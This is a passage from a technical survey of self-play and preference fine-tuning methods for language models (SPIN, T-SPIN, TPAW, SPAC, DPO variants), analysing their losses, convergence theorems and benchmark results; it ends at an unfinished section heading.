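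Wang, Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for five rounds with 50,000 demonstrations and averaged the scores on ten benchmarks. The average rose from 48.4 to 52.4 with SPACE, while SPIN peaked at 49.3. A self-play version of IPO peaked at 48.5, and one of SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, peaked at 49.4. The SimPO peak depends on one benchmark score that jumps by more than nine points in the final round and may be a misprint.

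The comparison with SPIN is harder to interpret because the paper prints SPIN's loss as ℓ(r(y)) − ℓ(r(ỹ)), a difference of two logistic losses, instead of ℓ(r(y) − r(ỹ)), the logistic loss of the difference. The printed version has no lower limit, because it keeps falling as the sample becomes less likely. If the experiments used it, the baseline was weaker than SPIN itself.

Drawing three samples per demonstration instead of one raised the average after the first round from 50.2 to 51.3, but after three rounds the average was 51.8 either way. Each round took 11.3 hours with three samples and 4.0 hours with one, on eight H100 GPUs.

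T-SPIN, the method of Wang, Sun and colleagues, keeps SPIN's weighting by differences and adds a third response. Before training begins, the initial model answers every prompt once. In each round the method prefers the demonstration y to the latest sample ỹ, and the latest sample to the initial one, y_0. Writing β for the factor on the log-probabilities and c for the weight of the added comparison, the loss is

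−log σ(u) − c log σ(v),

with u = β[ log π(y|x) − log π(ỹ|x) ] and v = β[ log π(ỹ|x) − log π(y_0|x) ]. The step is

β σ(−u) [ s(y) − s(ỹ) ] + c β σ(−v) [ s(ỹ) − s(y_0) ].

The latest sample is the worse response in one comparison and the better response in the other. Wang, Sun and colleagues set β = 1, with c = 0 in the first round, when the latest and initial samples come from the same model, and c = 0.1 afterwards. If the demonstration y3, the latest sample y2 and the initial sample y1 have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their multipliers at c = 0.1 are +0.375, −0.335 and −0.04. The comparison between the latest and initial samples barely changes this step. But if the latest sample matches the demonstration, the comparison between those two contributes nothing, and the remaining term contrasts the demonstration with the initial sample.

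T-SPIN also drops the reference model, so it trains the log-probability that governs generation. With SPIN, a demonstration can have a higher implicit reward than a sample and still be less likely under the model. Wang, Sun and colleagues found this in nearly half of the training pairs in SPIN's second round.

Removing the reference has a drawback in theory. When the model's distribution equals the expert's, the main term −log σ(u) is smallest if the margin u is 0 for every pair. In SPIN this means that the policy has not moved from the reference, whereas in T-SPIN it means that all responses are equally likely. With expert probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and a uniform initial model, exact optimisation would reach the expert's distribution in the first round, but in the next round the main term would pull the policy back towards uniform. At c = 0.1, the added comparison only partly offsets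 this pull. Real training runs probably stop well short of the optimum, so the problem may not appear in benchmark scores.

On ten benchmarks, T-SPIN raised the average score of Zephyr-7B from 38.6 to 43.5 in five rounds, using 50,000 demonstrations. SPIN peaked at 41.1, and SFT on 200,000 demonstrations reached 42.0. Two benchmarks account for nearly nine tenths of T-SPIN's gain: following formatting instructions, which rose from 2.8 to 31.1, and grade-school mathematics, which rose from 25.9 to 40.7. Without the comparison to initial samples, T-SPIN finished at 41.8, still above SPIN's final 40.6, so leaving out the reference model seems to help as well. The main comparison does not include SPACE.

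### Several past opponents

*Team-based self-play* (TPAW) uses more of the training history. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, train each round on samples from the three most recent models, and use the same three models as references. Each reference model π_j gives its own implicit reward r_j and its own margin for a pair. For one reference, the step is, apart from a constant factor,

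σ( r_j(ỹ) − a_j r_j(y) ) · [ a_j s(y) − s(ỹ) ].

The factor a_j is 6 if the demonstration is no more likely than it was under π_j, and 1 otherwise. The larger value is meant to stop demonstrations from losing probability during training. If the implicit rewards are −0.2 for the demonstration and −0.8 for the sample, SPIN would give both scores a weight of 0.35, while TPAW would give the demonstration's score a weight of 3.59 and the sample's 0.60.

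A second rule combines the three references by giving each a weight proportional to exp(−0.5 · margin), so the reference with the smallest margin gets the most weight. Margins of 0.2, 1 and 2 give weights of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20. The rule shifts training towards the newest reference, from which the policy has had the least time to move. Since the reference models' scores don't appear in the gradient, the references affect a given pair only through the two numbers that multiply s(y) and s(ỹ).

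At the start of a round, the policy equals the newest reference, so every demonstration has an implicit reward of zero relative to that reference and receives the factor of 6. At the start of the first round, there is no other reference and the samples are fresh, so the sampled term averages to zero and the expected step is six times SPIN's, which is a multiple of the SFT step. If the optimiser rescales its steps, the larger factor mainly reduces the sample's influence relative to the demonstration's.

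Li, Zhou and colleagues trained two models on 50,000 demonstrations and tested them on an older and a newer collection of six benchmarks each. The table gives the average scores, with the best of four rounds for SPIN and TPAW:

| Model and benchmarks | SFT | DPO | SPIN | TPAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, older | 63.9 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 66.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B, newer | 17.7 | 17.9 | 19.7 | 20.8 |
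| Qwen2.5-1.5B, older | 56.3 | 58.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, newer | 13.4 | 13.5 | 14.3 | 14.8 |

TPAW leads SPIN by more than a point on the larger model but by half a point or less on the smaller one. DPO has the smaller model's highest score on the older benchmarks, but it was trained on a different data set with preference labels, so its scores do not isolate the effect of the loss. From the third round on, TPAW also trains on three samples per demonstration, which makes those rounds longer than they would be with one.

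The advantage was clearer when training and testing both used grade-school mathematics problems. The smaller model improved from 51.3% to 56.9% with TPAW and to 54.6% with SPIN. In the ablations on this task, removing the team reduced accuracy the most. Teams of more than three did slightly worse, which Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute to weak samples from early models.

### An added SFT term

TPAW's factor of 6 gives extra weight to the demonstration. *Regularised preference optimisation* (RPO) does something similar for labelled pairs by adding the SFT loss on the preferred response to the DPO loss:

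−log σ(m) − c log π(y⁺|x).

The step becomes

[ β σ(−m) + c ] s(y⁺) − β σ(−m) s(y⁻).

DPO's two multipliers are always equal in size and opposite in sign, and both shrink toward zero as the margin grows. In RPO, the preferred response keeps a weight of at least c. With β = 1, c = 0.2 and a margin of 2, RPO's multipliers are 0.32 and −0.12, compared with 0.12 and −0.12 for DPO. At a margin of 5, DPO's multipliers are almost zero, while RPO is close to plain SFT with a weight of 0.2.

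A contrast with the model's own samples can have the same effect on average, as in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (SPAC; Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024). SPAC starts from a game between a policy and a critic. The policy aims for a higher reward than the responses in the data set. The critic chooses a reward that makes the policy look as bad as possible by comparison, but incurs a penalty if that reward contradicts the preference labels. This pessimism is meant to keep the policy from exploiting responses whose rewards the labels leave uncertain.

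Replacing the critic's reward with the implicit reward turns the game into a single loss. For a data-set response y′, a model sample ỹ and a labelled pair, it is

−[ r(y′) − r(ỹ) ] − c log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ),

where the model at the start of the round provides both ỹ and the reference. The first term treats the data-set response as a demonstration, and the second is the DPO loss. A single round with a very large c is DPO, and c = 0 gives SPIN with a linear loss.

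For their convergence proof, Ji and colleagues need a c that grows with the square root of the number of labelled pairs. Such large values can make training numerically unstable, so in the experiments they set c = 1 and passed the first term through a log-sigmoid as well. They also replaced r(y′) with the average of r(y⁺) and r(y⁻). The rejected response therefore gains weight from one term and loses it from the other. At the start of a round, where all margins are zero, the step is

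β [ ¾ s(y⁺) − ¼ s(y⁻) − ½ s(ỹ) ].

The fresh sample's score averages to zero, which leaves ¾ s(y⁺) − ¼ s(y⁻). This equals a quarter of the DPO difference s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) plus half of an SFT step on the preferred response, which is the same form as RPO. On average, SPAC differs from RPO only later in the round, when the samples are stale and the margins are nonzero.

The experiments started from a Mistral-7B model after SFT and used about 60,000 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled, split evenly across three rounds. SPAC raised the average score on six benchmarks from 60.1 to 64.5, and reached 63.1 after its first round. DPO on the full set reached 62.0, and SPIN peaked at 62.7 using the preferred responses as demonstrations. Unlike SPIN, SPAC also uses the rejected responses and their labels, so its lead over SPIN comes from the additional information as well as the different weighting.

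## How do step size and rounds affect convergence?

Convergence depends mainly on how far the policy moves before the model draws new samples. The step size η, the number of inner steps K and the constant β together set that distance. Moderate moves bring the policy closer to the expert's distribution in every round, while longer moves overshoot it, sometimes by more each round. The theorems cover two cases, rounds that minimise their loss exactly and rounds that take small noisy steps. Practical training falls between them.

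### Exact rounds

Suppose that each round of SPIN reaches the exact minimum of its logistic loss. As shown earlier, the reward that best separates demonstrations from samples of π_t is log(π_E/π_t), plus a constant for each prompt. SPIN's implicit reward in that round is β log(π/π_t), so the new policy satisfies

β log( π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x) ) = log( π_E(y|x)/π_t(y|x) ) + c(x).

Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives

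π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · ( π_E(y|x)/π_t(y|x) )^(1/β).

This is Theorem 5.4 of Chen and colleagues, who assume that the language model can represent the distribution on the right. To see how the rounds add up, let g_t(y) = log π_E(y|x) − log π_t(y|x) be the log-gap between the expert and the model. Then

g_{t+1}(y) = (1 − 1/β) g_t(y) + a constant shared by all responses.

Each round therefore multiplies the differences in log-gap between responses by 1 − 1/β. With β = 1 they vanish after one round, and with β = 2 they halve every round. For β between 1/2 and 1, the factor is between −1 and 0, so the policy overshoots but still converges. At β = 1/2 it oscillates indefinitely, and below 1/2 the oscillations grow.

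For a numerical case, let the expert in the three-response example answer y1, y2 and y3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and start from the uniform policy:

| β | Factor per round | Policy after one round | Policy after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | (0.30, 0.33, 0.37) | (0.28, 0.33, 0.39) |
| 2 | 0.5 | (0.26, 0.32, 0.42) | (0.23, 0.31, 0.46) |
| 1 | 0 | (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) | (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) |
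| 0.8 | −0.25 | (0.17, 0.29, 0.54) | (0.21, 0.30, 0.49) |
| 0.5 | −1 | (0.11, 0.24, 0.66) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| 0.1 | −9 | (0.0001, 0.006, 0.994) | (1.000, 0.000, 0.000) |

With β = 0.1, the first round puts 99% of the probability on y3. The model now gives y1 far less often than the expert does, so the second round puts almost all the probability on y1, the expert's least frequent answer.

Under the same formula, each round of SPIN raises probabilities that are too low and lowers those that are too high. Chen and colleagues infer from this that SPIN converges to the expert's distribution, but convergence also requires β > 1/2, a condition they do not state.

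If half of a round's samples come from π_t and half are reused from π_{t−1}, the denominator of the density ratio is the mixture q of the two policies, and the exact solution becomes π_t · (π_E/q)^(1/β). With β = 1, the policy in the example reaches the expert's distribution after the first round, but the next round moves it to (0.15, 0.27, 0.58) because half the samples still come from the uniform policy. Close to the expert's distribution, the remaining error shrinks by a factor of about 0.7 per round instead of disappearing in one round.

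### SPIN's optimality theorem

Chen and colleagues also prove an optimality theorem for every loss that SPIN allows. It assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the expert's distribution exactly, and it has two parts:

- If π_t equals the expert's distribution, the current parameters are a global minimum of the next round's loss for every β.
- If π_t differs from the expert's distribution, there is a β for which the current parameters are not a global minimum.

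A small enough β always works for the second part. When β is close to zero, the loss is almost linear in the margin, so only the average margin matters. A policy equal to π_E has an average margin of

β [ D_KL(π_E‖π_t) + D_KL(π_t‖π_E) ],

which is positive, so that policy has a lower loss than π_t.

The theorem identifies where the procedure can stop, but does not show whether it gets there. The example with β = 0.1 satisfies all the assumptions and still diverges. The two theorems also imply a tradeoff in choosing β, since a small β ensures that the procedure does not stop at a wrong policy, while exact rounds need a β above 1/2 to converge.

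### Why rounds should stop early

Chen and colleagues set β to 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5.0 for the fourth. If the first three rounds had reached their exact minima, each would have multiplied the log-gap by −9. But the benchmark average rose in all four rounds, probably because no round came near its minimum. Each round consisted of two passes over the data, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the first two rounds and 1 × 10⁻⁷ in the last two.

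A round first moves the policy toward the expert, even when the round's minimum is far from the expert. In the example with β = 0.1, the log-odds of y3 over y1 are 0 at the start, 0.92 under the expert and 9.16 at the minimum. Gradient descent passes close to the expert's distribution a tenth of the way to the minimum, where the log-odds reach 0.92 and the policy is about (0.21, 0.28, 0.51).

If training moved in a straight line toward the minimum and stopped a fraction s of the way there, the factor for the round would be 1 − s/β instead of 1 − 1/β. The rounds would then converge for any s below 2β, which is 0.2 when β = 0.1. Real training paths curve, but the calculation shows why the number of steps per round can matter more than where the minimum is.

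Early stopping also changes the effect of β. At an exact minimum, the model has moved less if β is larger. But with plain gradient descent, the first step is β/2 times an SFT step, so a larger β makes that step longer. RMSProp, the optimiser in SPIN's experiments, rescales gradients much as AdamW does, which largely removes β's effect on step length. A larger β still makes the weight σ(−m) fall sooner.

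Finite data give another reason to stop early. Most prompts have only one demonstration, so on the training set π_E puts all its probability on that response. No finite margin then minimises the loss, whatever β is, and longer training keeps widening the gap between the demonstration and the samples. Zeng and colleagues report a SPIN run whose score on a conversation benchmark fell by almost half in its second round. Overshooting could explain this drop, but they do not establish the cause.

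### A bound for noisy steps

Theorem 3.1 of Li and colleagues drops the assumption of exact rounds and covers RFT and IRFT with noisy gradients and stale samples. With a step size of order 1/√(TK), it gives

smallest average of ‖∇ℓ‖² over all steps = O( 1/√(TK) + 1/T ).

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, and O(·) hides factors that do not depend on T or K. If T and K both grow, some step along the way has a gradient close to zero. The theorem rests on three assumptions about the policy:

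- its probabilities lie between two positive constants, π_min and π_max;
- their gradients are no longer than a constant L_0;
- those gradients change at a limited rate, L_1, as the parameters change.

Li and colleagues derive two bounds from these assumptions and use them directly in the proof. The gradient of ℓ changes at a rate of at most L, and no gradient estimate has a norm greater than G. As printed, the first assumption puts a lower bound only on the largest response probability for each prompt, but the proof needs that bound for every response because it divides by the probability of whichever response occurs.

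The argument starts with one inner step, θ_{k+1} = θ_k + η g_k, where g_k is the paired estimate. Because the gradient of ℓ changes at a limited rate, the step gains at least

η ⟨g_k, ∇ℓ(θ_k)⟩ − (η²L/2) ‖g_k‖²,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. If g_k had the right average, the first part would average η‖∇ℓ(θ_k)‖². Stale samples give it a bias b_k, the exact gradient minus the average of g_k. The proof splits the resulting error with the inequality

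⟨b_k, ∇ℓ⟩ ≤ ½‖b_k‖² + ½‖∇ℓ‖².

The last term costs half of the expected gain. Adding up all TK steps and rearranging leaves

average ‖∇ℓ‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηTK) + ηLG² + average ‖b_k‖²,

where Δ is the distance from the starting value of ℓ to its maximum. The first term shrinks with more or longer steps. The second comes from noise and shrinks with shorter ones. A step size of order 1/√(TK) balances them, and both are then of order 1/√(TK).

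### The bias from stale samples

Li and colleagues bound the bias b_k by a constant L̃ times the distance that the parameters have moved from θ_0, their value at the start of the round:

‖b_k‖ ≤ L̃ ‖θ_k − θ_0‖ = L̃ η ‖g_0 + … + g_{k−1}‖.

In the three-response example with constant weights, the bias is exactly π_k − π_0, the difference between the current policy π_k and the policy π_0 at the start of the round. The paired update adds 1 to the demonstration's logit and subtracts 1 from the sample's, whatever the current parameters are, so its average within a round is π_E − π_0. The correct gradient is π_E − π_k.

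It follows that K inner steps of size η have the same average effect on the logits as a single SFT step of size Kη. With expert probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and a uniform start, one round gives:

- (0.29, 0.32, 0.39) when Kη = 1;
- (0.21, 0.28, 0.51) when Kη = 3;
- (0.04, 0.11, 0.84) when Kη = 10.

In the last case, the next round moves the policy to (0.21, 0.76, 0.03), and it keeps oscillating. Near the expert's distribution, the rounds converge only if Kη is below about 5.2. Doubling K while halving η keeps Kη the same, so only the noise changes.

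### A doubtful step in the proof

To finish the proof, Li and colleagues have to bound the squared length of g_0 + … + g_{k−1}. They replace the sum of these squared lengths over a round with G²K(K−1)/2, which means using kG² for a sum of k gradients. But assuming only that each gradient has length at most G gives a bound of k²G², because k vectors of length G that point the same way add up to a vector of length kG.

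The smaller bound would hold on average for independent, zero-mean gradients, whose sum grows like a random walk. Gradients that make progress share a direction, so their sum grows faster. If y3 is the only demonstration and the samples come from the uniform policy, each estimate averages (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) and has a squared length of at most 2. For k = 100, the expected sum has a squared length of about 6,700, while kG² is 200.

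With k²G², the bias term becomes K/T instead of 1/T. The two versions lead to different advice about large K. For 10,000 steps in total, and without the constants, the terms are:

| Rounds T | Inner steps K | 1/√(TK) | Bias term as printed, 1/T | Bias term from bounded gradients, K/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 |

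In the printed version, increasing K with T fixed can only improve the bound, and the bias term stays below the other term as long as K is at most T. Li and colleagues conclude that the bias does not harm final convergence. If the bias term is K/T instead, increasing K eventually makes the bound worse, and the bias term stays below the other term only if K³ is at most T.

The printed rate holds under the extra condition that ηKL̃ is below about 1/4. Each estimate is the sum of its mean and noise. The noise is independent from step to step, so it adds up like a random walk and contributes the 1/T term. The mean is the true gradient plus the bias that has already built up. Under the condition, the mean's contribution is a small fraction of the average ‖∇ℓ‖² on the left of the inequality and can be moved there. With a step size of order 1/√(TK), the condition limits K to a constant fraction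 of T, so the 1/T rate is sound for many short rounds but not for a few long ones.

Shorter steps also help. If K/T is the right bias term for the original step size, the best step size for long rounds is of order (TK³)^(−1/3), which gives a bound of order T^(−2/3). For T = K = 100, this step is about a fifth as long as 1/√(TK), and the bound falls from about 1 to about 0.1. The bound still depends on the number of rounds, T, so no step size can make up for drawing samples only once.

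### What the theorem leaves open

With T = 1, the bound does not vanish under either version, however large K is. Both Li and colleagues' RFT experiments and a single round of SPIN have T = 1. In one of their main IRFT settings, T is 5 and training makes two passes over 50,000 demonstrations. If each step uses 16 pairs, as the listed batch sizes per GPU suggest, K is 1,250, whereas the theorem's rate assumes that T is larger than K.

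The practical method differs from the theorem in other ways. For RFT, the proof assumes that the policy step finds the exact optimum for the current reward, while the experiments approximate it with PPO. The experiments also use RMSProp and a logistic weight instead of plain gradient steps. Finally, the theorem concerns the smallest gradient of the whole run, but nobody measures the exact gradient, so the step at which the smallest one occurred is unknown.

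A small gradient does not guarantee a good policy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what the policy converges to. If the rewards are stored in a table, every stationary point is a global maximum, but a neural network can have other stationary points, including saddle points. Even a global maximum only gives the policy that best imitates the available demonstrations. In their 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues note that SFT cannot exactly minimise its loss with a neural network either, and that they know of no study of how the resulting errors affect performance.

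The constants in the bound can also be very large. G is proportional to 1/π_min and L to 1/π_min², so both LG² and L̃²G² grow like 1/π_min⁴. If the least likely of three responses has a probability of 0.01, that factor is 10⁸. For a language model, the least likely sequence of 100 tokens has a probability below 10^−510, which makes the bound too large to be useful in practice.

Much of this growth comes from the proof method. Li and colleagues write the score as ∇π/π and bound the numerator and denominator separately, even though the two shrink together in a softmax. For the logits in the example, a paired update has a squared length of at most 2, and the gradient of ℓ changes at a rate of at most 1/2, no matter how unlikely a response becomes. A proof that assumed bounded scores directly would keep the same dependence on T and K with far smaller constants, although these would still grow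 with response length and the network's sensitivity.

### Fresh samples with a lagging policy

The earlier IRL algorithm of Zeng, Garcia and colleagues avoids stale samples by drawing a new sequence from the latest policy for every reward step. It is still biased because that policy lags behind the optimal one.

They prove that the algorithm reaches an ε-approximate stationary point after O(ε⁻²) steps of each kind. If ε refers to the squared gradient, N steps give a bound of order 1/√N, which matches the part of Li and colleagues' bound that does not come from stale samples. For a fixed reward, the policy's error shrinks by a constant factor per step, so the policy can keep up with a reward that changes slowly.

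When a whole response counts as one action, the lag disappears in principle. The policy step sets each action's probability in proportion to the exponential of its reward plus its expected future value. No actions follow a complete response, so its future value is zero and a single step gives the optimal policy. We can carry out that step in the three-response example. For a language model, the normalising sum again makes it infeasible, and the lag returns because reinforcement learning carries out the step imperfectly.

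### Faster rates with preference labels

With human labels, the target stays the same from round to round. If a Bradley–Terry judge labels the pairs and the reference model stays fixed, DPO has the same optimal policy for any source of pairs that covers all the responses. The recursion with the factor 1 − 1/β therefore does not arise, and the choice of pairs affects only the speed of convergence.

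In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) measure convergence speed for a softmax with one parameter per response, exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1. The error for a pair of responses is its true margin minus its implicit margin. They use a step size of 1/(β²n), where n is the number of possible responses. A smaller β calls for a larger step because β appears in both the gradient and the implicit reward.

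If the pairs are uniformly random, the error after T steps is at most 0.588^T. Two other ways of choosing pairs give 0.5^(2^T − 1) and 0.611^(2^T − 1), where the exponent roughly doubles with every step:

| Steps | Uniform pairs | Mixture based on the true reward | Mixture based on the implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

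The difference comes from the slope of the logistic function. For small errors, the gradient of a pair is the error times the slope σ′ at the pair's margin, which is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and 0.20 at a margin of 1. A step that exactly corrects a pair with a margin of 0 therefore leaves about a fifth of the error at a margin of 1. Choosing each pair with a probability proportional to 1/σ′ cancels the difference, and one step size then suits all pairs. Because

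1/σ′(m) = 2 + e^m + e^(−m),

a mixture achieves this. One part draws both responses uniformly. The other favours a high reward for one response and a low reward for its partner. The true reward is unknown in practice, so the usable version substitutes the implicit reward.

Shi and colleagues show that the uniform sampler is slower, using an example of three responses with rewards of 0, 1/3 and 1. Near the optimum, its error shrinks by at most a constant factor per step for any step size up to 2/(β²n).

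Noise removes much of the advantage. When the gradients have random errors of small scale ν, both mixtures are guaranteed to reach a typical error of at most 14ν after about log(1/ν) steps, although the version with implicit rewards must also reject some pairs with large margins. For ν = 0.001, that is an error of 0.014 after six steps. Shi and colleagues have no such guarantee for uniform pairs.

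The language-model experiments approximate the mixture by combining the logits of the current and reference models, and they run for three rounds. On a safety data set, the final model trained with the new sampler beat the reference model in 80.7% of comparisons, against 73.3% for ordinary DPO and 78.3% for DPO with both responses from the current model. On a second data set, the new sampler reached 84.4%, ordinary DPO 79.0%, and DPO with both responses from the current model 83.5%. The difference between 84.4% and 83.5% is within the variation between runs. After two rounds on the second data set, a simpler method that pairs a current sample with a reference sample was ahead of the new sampler, with 80.3% against 77.7%. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results. These experiments support a modest benefit from choosing pairs well, but it is much smaller than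 the gap between the theoretical rates.

Adjusting the step size instead of the pairs gives a similar correction. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) analyses DPO one sampled pair at a time and gives an optimal step size of 1/(β²σ′), where σ′ is the sigmoid's slope between the pair's current and true margins. The optimal step is 4/β² for a margin near 0, 9.5/β² near 2 and 150/β² near 5. In a softmax with separate parameters, this step fully corrects the sampled pair but disturbs other pairs. If pairs are drawn uniformly at random, it reduces the variance of the remaining reward errors by half on average with three responses, but by only about 1% with 100. The optimal step also depends on the true margin, so a practical method can only approximate it.

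*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows convergence to the true model in a different simplified setting, where the response is a number drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of the prompt. Higher-quality preferred responses speed up convergence. For a fixed reference, the optimal weights are γ w_ref + (1 − γ) w\*, a blend of the reference weights and the true ones. If every round used the last policy as its reference and solved this problem exactly, the distance to w\* would shrink to γ times its previous value each round. This resembles SPIN's recursion with β above 1, where each round covers only part of the remaining distance and so never overshoots.

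### Flat regions of the loss

Logistic losses can also slow training when the two kinds of response are too easy to tell apart. Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, prove this for data and noise drawn from two normal distributions with equal variance and means R standard deviations apart. The model must learn the mean of the data and its own normalising constant.

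If the model starts at the noise distribution, its loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The lowest possible loss is of order exp(−R²/8), which is 0.14 for R = 4 and 0.000004 for R = 10. The gradient is about as small in a ring around the optimum. Because the loss curves sharply at the starting point, the usual step-size rules allow only short steps. To cross the ring, gradient descent then needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with R². Newton's method with a standard step size has the same problem. The problem remains with unlimited data, so it comes from the shape of the loss rather than sampling error.

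Liu and colleagues address this by dividing each gradient by its length, so that every step covers the same distance. In the bell-curve example, reaching an error of δ then takes on the order of 1/δ² steps. For a broader class of distributions, they also replace the logistic loss with an exponential one and prove a polynomial bound on the number of steps. In experiments on synthetic data and images of handwritten digits, the two losses did about equally well with normalised steps, and both did better than with ordinary gradient descent.

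Small differences per token can add up to a similar separation over a long response. If the KL divergence between the expert's and the model's next-token distributions averages 0.1 per token, the divergence over 300 tokens is 30. Two normal distributions with equal variance and that divergence are about 7.7 standard deviations apart, and their lowest loss is of order 0.0006. This comparison is only rough because a language model has no normalising constant to learn.

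In self-play, the loss is not flat at the start of a round because every pair begins with a logistic weight of ½. It flattens later, once the model separates most pairs easily. When β is below ½, this flattening is useful because it slows the approach to a minimum that lies beyond the expert's distribution. RMSProp counteracts this slowing by rescaling small gradients, somewhat like Liu and colleagues' normalised steps, so the learning rate and the number of steps must be low enough to keep the round short.

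## How often should samples be refreshed in practice?

When the amount of training is held constant, drawing new samples more often has had little measurable effect on a model's benchmark scores. Further rounds often raise scores, but they also add training steps and usually reset the reference model, so fresh samples may not be the cause. In one experiment, however, the second round of SPIN badly damaged the model's written answers.

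### Equal training, different numbers of rounds

In 2024, Li and colleagues compared IRFT runs with the same amount of training but different numbers of rounds. They used 50,000 demonstrations from UltraChat200k, a collection of chatbot dialogues, and started from either Pythia-1.4B or a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model that had already been through SFT on the same dialogues.

A one-round run generates all 50,000 responses first and then makes two passes over the pairs. A five-round run splits the prompts into five parts, and the model responds to one part, trains on the resulting pairs twice and moves on to the next. Both runs generate 50,000 responses and use each one twice, but samples in the five-round run never get more than a fifth as old as the oldest samples in the one-round run. Every run used β = 0.1 and the RMSProp optimiser, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the first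 two passes and 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the next two.

The scores below are averages over the six Open LLM Leaderboard tests, which cover common-sense reasoning, general knowledge, truthfulness and grade-school mathematics. The steps per round are based on 16 pairs per step.

| Passes over the data | Rounds | Steps per round | 7B model | 1.4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – | 59.48 | 37.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 6,250 | 60.32 | 37.35 |
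| 2 | 5 | 1,250 | 60.71 | 37.36 |
| 2 | 8 | about 780 | 59.85 | 37.43 |
| 4 | 2 | 6,250 | 61.02 | 37.18 |
| 4 | 10 | 1,250 | 61.03 | 37.69 |
| 4 | 16 | about 780 | 60.25 | 37.57 |

After two passes, the 7B model scores 0.39 points higher with five rounds than with one, but 0.47 points lower with eight rounds than with one. After four passes, its scores with two and ten rounds differ by only 0.01. It scores slightly lower with sixteen rounds and four passes than with one round and two passes.

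Five rounds score higher than one only because of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Five rounds score 39.99 on it, against 36.57 for one round. On the other five tests, one round averages slightly higher, at 65.06 against 64.85. After ten rounds, the TruthfulQA score is back down to 36.84, while the score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, has risen from 31.24 to 34.34. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so a score near 33% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and some of this change is probably due to chance. Li and colleagues report one score per setting, without error bars.

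They also repeated part of the comparison using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Five rounds scored 60.87, one round 60.13 and SFT 59.86. This time the 0.74-point lead of five rounds over one does not depend on TruthfulQA alone, so it is the best evidence for using five rounds.

The ranking differs for the 1.4B model. Eight rounds do slightly better than five after two passes, and two rounds score below the untrained starting point after four passes. The average after SFT is 37.27. The sixteen-round entry contains an error, since its six scores average 38.02, not the printed 37.57. Changing the score on the ARC science questions from 56.34 to 53.65 would reconcile the two averages, and the other runs with five or more rounds all scored 53.75 on that test.

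Li and colleagues recommend five rounds as a default and suggest that more frequent generation may add variance, but their scores are too close together to establish either point. Five rounds is a reasonable choice, though the data would support one, two or ten almost as well. A firmer answer would need several runs per setting and a step size tuned separately for each number of rounds, because how far the policy moves in a round depends on both the step size and the number of rounds.

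### SPIN's gains from round to round

Repeated rounds produced larger gains in SPIN's original experiments, which started from an earlier version of the same Zephyr model and also used 50,000 prompts from UltraChat200k. MT-Bench, the second benchmark in the table, has 80 two-turn questions, and a language model grades the answers out of 10.

| Round | Peak learning rate | β | Leaderboard | MT-Bench |
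|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 58.14 | 5.94 |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 60.80 | 6.46 |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 62.12 | 6.65 |
| 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 62.97 | 6.78 |
| 4 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 | 63.16 | – |

An extra epoch of SFT from the same starting point lowered the leaderboard average to 57.23. DPO on about 62,000 labelled pairs raised the average to 61.31, but two rounds of SPIN raised it more.

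The SPIN paper also tested whether old samples were limiting the model's improvement. The experiment extended the first round to more epochs on the same samples and compared the result with the second round. Epochs after the first two added little, and none of the longer runs reached the second round's score.

This suggests that one round can improve the model only so much, but old samples may not be the reason. The second round added new responses to the first round's samples, which doubled the number of pairs. It also reset the reference model and therefore the logistic weights, which shrink during a long round and slow training even if the samples are still useful. A run that reset the reference but used only the old samples would separate these effects.

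The shrinking gains could be a sign that the model was reaching its limit, which is how the SPIN paper interprets them. But smaller gains were likely in any case, because the learning rate fell to a fifth of its earlier value in the third round and β rose fiftyfold in the fourth.

Two of the six leaderboard tests account for almost four fifths of the total improvement. The GSM8K score rose from 26.76 to 38.97 and the TruthfulQA score from 43.73 to 54.90. Li and colleagues point out that they used a newer version of the Zephyr model, which already scored 31.92 on GSM8K and so had less room for improvement. In a comparison using the same evaluation software, the newer version scored 34.19 on GSM8K and the older one 26.23, but the older one had the higher average over all six tests.

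The leaderboard averages from the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable, so only changes within one set are informative. Li and colleagues report an ARC score of 74.83 for their starting model in the main table and 58.02 for the newer model in their comparison of versions, so the two tables appear to use different forms of the test.

### A second round that failed

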